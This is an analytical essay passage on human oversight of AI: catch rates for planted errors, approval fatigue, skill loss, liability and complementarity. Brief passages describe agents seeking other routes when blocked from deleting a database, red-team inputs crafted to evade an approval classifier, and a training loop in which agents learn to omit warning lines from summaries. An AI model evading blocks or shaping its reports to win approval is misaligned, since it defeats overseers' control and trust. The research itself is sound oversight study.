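The evidence on treatment decisions is more complicated. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice and the patient is then harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It included doctors because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts rather than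 juries. The patient in the story has ovarian cancer, and the AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

American participants gave an average score of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose, and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice scored about the same, at 5.16 and 5.03. But a doctor who rejects advice to use the standard dose also departs from normal practice, so part of the 0.71-point gap may have nothing to do with the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment removes this problem. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 when the AI recommended it and 5.03 when it didn't, while those who gave the unusual dose scored 5.16 and 4.74. For both doses, doctors scored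 about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed with them.

German doctors also rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 against 6.03), so replacing juries with experts may not remove the penalty. Tacconelli and colleagues see their results as mostly good news, because malpractice law needn't discourage doctors from using AI. The same results are worrying for anyone who counts on doctors to contradict AI when it's wrong. However, they come from a single invented case, and participants rated reasonableness instead of awarding damages.

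A hospital can reduce the penalty by having radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result as well as after. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly overruled an AI's warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when AI wasn't mentioned, although the participants and the question were different. Reading every scan twice takes longer, but it lets the radiologist form an opinion before the AI can influence it.

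According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and that make AI companies carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform. A doctors' association has an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability. A broad shield could weaken supervision, because a doctor who can't be sued for accepting bad advice has less reason to check it. Legislators could limit the shield to doctors who recorded their own reading first, which would reward them for checking.

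### Skills that fade

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and no fear of lawsuits can lose the ability to review. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people get worse at skills they don't use, and machines tend to fail in unusual situations that require a lot of skill. Bainbridge also observed that operators at the time had learned to run their plants by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience.

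Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's cases, is a well-known example. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, a mistake that would have been easy to correct, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude. The automation normally handled that part of the flight.

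The best-known medical evidence comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths. They then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

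The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before they began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they began using it, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If lost skill explains the whole fall, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

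*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the study had no randomised comparison between the two periods, so part of the fall could come from the season, the mix of patients or some other trend rather than lost skill. Random assignment after the AI arrived stopped doctors from keeping the difficult patients for the examinations with AI, but it doesn't make the patients seen in winter comparable with those seen in autumn. The fall was also larger in centres that started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but chance would produce the same pattern, since a centre with an unusually good quarter will probably do worse in the next one.

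Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing out suspicious spots and searched less actively without it. That habit might be quick to reverse, but a doctor who trained with AI from the beginning may never have learned to search alone.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor has to follow an agent's plan, its tools, its intermediate results and its own account of what it is doing, and these arrive faster than a person can read them. In one study they cite, even experienced programmers took shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent would follow its plan or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. Beginners are at greater risk because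 they may never learn to do the work they're supposed to check.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This is their reply to the common objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The difference is a good reason to expect supervision to be more tiring, but it doesn't show that skills will decline further than they did with earlier tools. Much of their evidence on agents comes from early studies and self-reports.

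A better objection is that airlines became much safer over the decades as pilots flew less and less by hand, so automation can be worth some loss of skill. Bainbridge's argument is strongest against organisations that automate a task but still rely on the same people to take over when the automation fails. If a clerk has forgotten how to process invoices without the agent, that is a serious problem mainly if the finance department plans to process them by hand when the agent fails.

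### When approval becomes a habit

Reviewers can also become less careful even if they keep their skills. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, criticised the belief that human approval is the gold standard for supervising agents. The technology news site The Next Web reports that he compared human approvers to a nurse in a hospital emergency department. On the first day the nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms the nurse responds less reliably and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

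He offers no measurements, but the mechanism fits the accounts department well. Careful checking makes no difference to the 950 payments a day that are already correct. With the figures from the first section, a three-minute check costs more than it saves once the catch rate falls below about 26%. A clerk who has stopped reading also blocks fewer good payments, but even if f fell to zero, the check would lose money at any catch rate below 20%.

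Mitchell and colleagues describe how tired reviewers could make the agent worse. Developers may treat an approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it. Suppose an agent sometimes writes "no delivery note found" in its summary of an invoice and sometimes leaves the line out. The clerk stops to investigate summaries that include the line and approves those that omit it. Training on those approvals would teach the agent to leave the line out, so c would fall, while e would rise or stay the same. This loop doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't report observing it.

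Amazon's conduct that year seems to contradict Brandwine. In March 2026 its retail website suffered several serious outages in a week, including a six-hour one in which millions of customers couldn't check out or see prices. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with AI help. Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company then added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI.

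The two positions can be reconciled, because a senior engineer who examines a few consequential changes a day does a different job from someone who clicks "approve" every minute. The engineer also knows the system well enough to form an independent opinion. But if AI lets programmers make several times as many changes, senior engineers will have so many to review that their work will resemble the job Brandwine describes.

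By Amazon's account, the engineer in the March outage was already acting as a human executive, with the agent as adviser. That arrangement didn't prevent the outage, and the company responded by adding a second person to check the first.

### What the critics want instead

Brandwine proposes restricting what agents can do instead of requiring constant approval. Amazon uses fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly propose letting low-risk actions go ahead automatically, while requiring a person's confirmation for medium-risk actions and independent verification for high-risk ones.

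Tight permissions can lead people to approve requests out of habit, the problem they're meant to solve. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and its permissions cover 190 of them, a person has to consider ten requests. If they cover only 100, the person has to consider 100 and will soon approve them out of habit. The company can avoid this by refusing everything outside the limits, but then the agent gets less done. The agent may also try to get the same result another way, as Brandwine describes agents doing when they're told they can't delete a database. Amazon gets much better results by explaining that the deletion would disrupt live services. The block is still needed, though, because the agent may ignore the explanation.

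Brandwine also wants one person to be responsible for each agent throughout. Amazon's logs record which employee an agent acted for, and if the agent's script causes an outage, the employee who deployed it is responsible. IBM, which The Next Web also cites, wants people to be accountable at every stage of development and warns that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

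Holding a single owner responsible is better than blaming the last clerk to approve a decision. But the owner may also become a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for someone blamed for failures they had little control over. A manager who installs an AI purchasing agent didn't train the model and can't inspect its reasoning. By Elish's standard, the company can fairly hold the manager responsible for what they do control, such as the agent's permissions and the decision to keep using it, provided the manager can switch it off even if the sales director objects.

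A brief from the American Medical Association instead divides responsibility among doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, giving each distinct duties (reported in Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). This matches responsibility to control better than making one party responsible, since only the developer can fix the model and only the hospital can give a radiologist time for a second reading. But it also lets each party blame the others when a patient is hurt.

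Full automation would end approval fatigue and stop reviewers from being blamed unfairly, and it makes sense where the model decides better alone than with a person checking it. Mitchell and colleagues oppose it for agents, because nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent may fail. They would rather make the reviewer's job bearable. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, rotate between tasks and sometimes do the work without AI. Managers would plant known errors to test whether reviewers were still paying attention, and drop targets that reward speed. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse, and that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

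These measures also conflict with automating whatever the machine does better, because people who practise on real cases will make some mistakes that the machine wouldn't. The harm may be small. If the accounts department processes 50 of its 1,000 daily invoices by hand, and its clerks get 8% wrong compared with the agent's 5%, this adds one or two errors a day. A hospital would find this harder to justify to the patients whose scans were used for practice, and might do better to let its radiologists practise on old scans with known results.

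## Do people notice when the model is wrong?

Researchers measure how many errors people catch by giving them outputs with known errors, often planted for the test. In most of the experiments below, people caught between a third and two thirds of the errors, but in the largest they caught about one in seven. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, an assumption that "does not always hold true".

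The usual explanation for missed errors is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that people given an automated cue are less likely to seek other information or to think through all the information they have. People may also look at the right evidence and still be persuaded by the machine's answer. Some missed errors involve no bias, because the reviewer would have got the case wrong without the machine.

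### How reviewers miss errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. In one of these tasks, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

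Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The researchers traced where checking failed in the other 43:

| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that wasn't the actual fault | 5 |
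| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Of the 43 misses, 28 happened because people looked in the wrong place and only six because they didn't look. A log showing that a clerk opened each payment file and ran a check would look much the same for a good review and a useless one, so it would do little to help a manager judge whether the clerk is really reviewing payments.

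Asking reviewers how confident they are wouldn't help much in finding the errors they miss. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it. Time was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

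The 39% figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Participants caught 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a task about overlapping class times. The tasks were also small, and the participants had little at stake. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more.

Persuasion is easier to see when people answer a question before they see the model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own.

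CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92 cases, the physicians' first answers, given before they saw CORA's, were right 48 times, and their final answers were right 31 times. They therefore missed 61 of CORA's errors. In 44 of these their first answer was already wrong, and in the other 17 they gave up a right answer. Teaching these physicians to resist CORA could have prevented at most those 17 misses, because they would have needed to know more dermatology to catch the other 44.

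Of the 17 cases in which physicians abandoned their own right answer, 15 were among the 23 where they judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer. The other 2 were among the 25 where they judged that none did. Physicians had good reason to take citations seriously, since CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters saw a supporting citation and 66% of the time when they didn't. But the physicians rated the citations themselves, so the two groups of cases weren't randomised, and questions on which a wrong answer has apparent support may be harder.

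An agent's account of its own work can persuade people in the same way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. People who accepted wrong answers often said the steps seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

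In the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three people noticed the error, but none of them reached the right answer. In the error formula, an error is caught only if the person corrects it, so studies that count only detection probably overstate the catch rate.

### Doctors and wrong advice

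In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to use recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

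Graders scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors who got error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases had no errors. If both groups did equally well on error-free cases, the second group got only about 62% of the flawed cases right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of their correct answers on those cases probably came from doctors who never saw the error. The course wasn't enough to prevent these mistakes, but the trial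 can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had taken it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. This is a fair criticism of the label "automation bias", because Qazi's comparison group received correct advice from the same machine. A trial could isolate the machine's influence by giving everyone the same wrong advice and telling half of them it came from a colleague.

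If they are right, the catch rate is just as low, so the error formula stays the same, but the remedy changes. If people struggle to reject any plausible statement, warning them about AI in particular will achieve little. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, by researchers who had also found that physicians couldn't effectively filter out inaccurate advice, responds that designers can change how a machine presents its advice, whereas nobody can regulate the advice that doctors give each other.

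*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

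A model can also get worse while people are using it, for instance after a faulty update. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they set its advice to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and always wrong in the last ten.

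Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors. That is only eight percentage points better than ignoring the AI and tossing a coin between the two possible answers. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

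Half the participants also gave an answer before they saw the AI's. These first answers didn't get significantly worse over the four blocks, but participants' confidence in them fell significantly, and sooner than their trust in the AI did. This suggests that participants tended to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure contributed to this.

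Some groups of reviewers resist wrong advice better than others. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, reviewers accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and followed right advice more than wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites earlier work in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. They presumably rejected it in the rest, but 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

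Reviewers can also trust a model too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, but also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make a mistake. Such distrust raises both the catch rate and the false-block rate.

### Approving an agent's commands

The catch rate is lowest in work like the accounts clerk's, where a person approves one small action after another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated classifier would make most of these decisions by default. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test behind the change.

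The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%) and approved the other 910. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

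Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six commands that the classifier allowed.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Amazon's Eric Brandwine had described this decline, known as approval fatigue, without giving figures. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in the session.

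In ordinary use, people reject 3% of single permission requests and 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may well do so, since plans require more thought and there are far fewer of them. But users can also reject a sound plan because they want the work done another way, which is rarely a reason to reject a simple request such as listing the files in a folder. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch.

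Many users had already turned off some or all of the review. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, so human approval caught no errors in those sessions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because the announcement promotes a feature that lets customers run its agent for longer without interruption. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where destroying a database had no real consequences for them, so people probably do better with their own code. But the artificial setting alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

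The announcement doesn't include a false-block rate for the testers or the classifier. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't separate dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

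The classifier is a learned model, so it can't offer the guarantee that a fixed payment limit does. It missed 116 dangerous commands in this test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried examples designed to get past the classifier. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

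### What these rates do to the error count

A catch rate is of little use on its own, because error after supervision is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, where e is the model's error rate, c is the catch rate and f is the share of right outputs that people spoil. Several of these studies also give enough data to calculate f. In Chanda's study, the physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right (10%). *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians using a decision aid were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40% when it was wrong, so f was 37.5%.

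The table applies each pair of rates to the accounts department's 1,000 daily invoices, 50 of which the agent gets wrong.

| Study | Catch rate (c) | False-block rate (f) | Wrong outcomes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | none | none | 50 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | 54% | 0% | 23 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old display | 54% | 8% | 102 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 34% | 10% | 132 |
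| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | 46% | 18% | 195 |
| *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* | 40% | 38% | 386 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | not reported | at least 30 |
| Anthropic's testers | 14% | not reported | at least 43 |

Most of the supervisors for whom both rates are available would add errors. Rearranging the formula shows that a supervisor helps only when the model's error rate is higher than f/(c + f). For the physicians using CORA, that threshold is 24%, and CORA was wrong only 12.5% of the time. With CORA, they got 17.4% of their answers wrong, much better than the 29% they got wrong alone but worse than if they had copied CORA every time. The clinicians diagnosing autism would reduce errors only if their aid were wrong more than 48% of the time.

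The last column doesn't predict how a real accounts department would perform, because a "false block" in the medical studies means that a doctor saw the right answer to a difficult question and still settled on a wrong one. A clerk who compares an invoice with a purchase order should rarely reject a correct payment. With the programmers' catch rate of 39%, the clerk would reduce errors as long as the false-block rate f stayed below about 2%. With the testers' catch rate of 14%, f would have to stay below 0.7%.

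But false blocks are the weakest measurement in these experiments. The two displays in the agent study had the same catch rate, 13 of 24 wrong answers. The whole difference between 102 and 23 wrong outcomes arises because people mistakenly rejected two of 24 right answers with one display and none with the other. That could easily be chance, since a true rate of up to about 12% is compatible with none in 24.

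The heart-sound study allows only a range for f. In the first block, the AI was wrong 10% of the time and the participants using it were wrong 18.5% of the time, nearly twice as often. If the participants caught all the AI's errors, they must have answered wrongly in 21% of the cases it got right. If they caught none, the figure is 10%.

Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than in the accounts department. In the display study, half of the agent's answers were wrong, and people caught 54% of the errors. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones and caught it 14% of the time. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but people may well search less carefully when they rarely find anything. If so, most laboratory studies overestimate how well a clerk would do with an agent that is right 95% of the time.

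### Deciding before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own view first, but in a heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who did so performed no better overall than those who saw the AI's advice first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who answered first caught 52% of its errors, compared with 65% for the others. Schlicker and colleagues had expected answering first to help, and earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance.

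With 24 people in each group, that 13-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but better evidence that any benefit isn't large. All the physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more favourable result from Everett and colleagues. In their randomised trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the trial compared overall performance, which can improve even if doctors catch no more of the AI's errors.

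A hospital may still want its doctors to answer first, for legal protection and to keep them in practice. By comparing first answers with final ones, the hospital can also tell whether its doctors miss errors because the AI changes their minds or because they wouldn't have known the answer, and those problems need different solutions.

### Explanations and citations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the most encouraging result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 points higher than the radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher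 than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list of five brought no clear improvement.

Part of the 7.2 points may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show this, because radiologists would also score higher if a good explanation made them accept more of the model's correct answers.

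Other studies suggest that explanations mostly do the latter. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI. The advice made their diagnoses less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations. The paper also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

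In Chanda's study, a supporting citation made physicians more likely to drop their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they had started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they saw a supporting citation and 34% of the time if they didn't. In the formula, convincing support seems to lower both f and c. This helps when the model is usually right and its errors do about as much harm as anyone else's, but it makes the clerk less likely to stop the payment to a fraudster, which is the error the clerk is there to catch.

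Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built their new display to try to avoid this. It broke each task into requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions the agent had made, and linked every item to the evidence. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the old display. But people didn't spot more errors with the new display, and when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

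The ticks may be to blame, because they followed the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick next to it. In an earlier comparison of three designs, people caught 65% of wrong answers with a checklist of requirements but only 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Each design was used with different tasks, which may explain the gap, but a flowchart does lead people to judge whether the plan was sensible when the error is in how the agent carried it out. For an invoice, a link to the delivery note with no tick is probably better than a line reading "delivery confirmed" with a tick.

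### Track records and warning lights

A clerk might review more carefully if the screen showed how often the agent had been wrong on similar invoices, but none of these experiments tests that directly. Participants in the heart-sound study received a single accuracy figure for all cases, and it seems to have made them too trusting once the AI began to fail.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, a second trial by Qazi's team. The trial gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different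 families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the best evidence here for any remedy, because it comes from a randomised trial in which half the advice was wrong. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped, but the traffic light is more likely to have helped because it varied from case to case. If so, the three models helped detect the errors, and the physicians only had to notice a warning. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it means the method works only as well as the models that set the light. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green, and the physician will have another reason to accept the wrong answer.

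### Visible failures and feedback

People are good at noticing errors that have been flagged. In some of Dissanayake's tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily identified those faults. The researchers also wanted to know whether such a failure would make people more careful afterwards.

Encountering an error seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a manager who plants known errors to keep clerks alert would need to plant a great many, since nearly all the other invoices are correct.

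Telling people what they had missed may have a longer-lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They had fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and fixed 51% afterwards, though their confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks addressed what the task required, and they recognised the defect more often when the evidence appeared. Practice could explain some of the gain, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

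Knowing the work also seems to help, perhaps more than knowing the tool. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, though they still missed over half. These results compare different people rather than test the effect of training, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Even so, they make the loss of skill among people who rely on AI more worrying, because a department could train every clerk to use the agent and still have nobody who recognises a bad invoice.

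## Do people and models decide better together than apart?

A person who misses most of a model's errors may still decide better with the model than without it. The dermatology physicians who consulted CORA did much better than they had alone, but worse than if they had copied its answer every time.

A hospital deciding whether to buy a model can compare how accurately a doctor decides with the model and alone. If the law or the hospital's own policy requires a doctor to decide, it may need no other comparison. To find out whether the doctor's involvement makes decisions more accurate, the hospital can compare the pair with whichever of the two is more accurate alone. Researchers call it complementarity or synergy when the pair beats both the person and the model.

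### What complementarity requires

Suppose a person and a model each answer the same 100 questions. The model gets 90 right and the person gets 80 right:

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 74 |
| Only the model | 16 |
| Only the person | 6 |
| Neither | 4 |

The pair could get 96 cases right if the person always knew which answer to trust. For this to happen, there must be cases that only the person gets right, and the person must be able to tell those 6 from the 16 that only the model gets right. All 22 look alike at first because the person and the model disagree in each one.

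If the person settles the 22 disagreements by tossing a coin, the total falls to 85, and if they always defer to the model, it stays at 90. If they keep their own answer in 5 of the 6 cases where they are right and in 4 of the 16 where they are wrong, the pair gets 91 right. The pair beats the model whenever good overrides outnumber bad ones, which is the same condition as the person catching more errors than they add through false blocks.

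People and AI systems often meet the first requirement, which is that they make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because their errors differed systematically and cancelled out. When a group pools its answers, no single doctor has to work out when the machine is wrong. An executive with the final say must do this, and it is usually the harder requirement to meet.

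Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe how researchers used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

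If the errors were independent, the person, the AI or both would be right about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. Both tasks therefore left plenty of room to improve on the AI, but only the bird-watchers did better than it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who can barely spot a fake review probably also can't tell when the AI has missed one.

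### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare the 370 results, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, so the average person with AI did better than roughly 74% of people without it. But pairs fell short of the better party by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This average hides large differences:

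| Results included | Pair compared with the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 |

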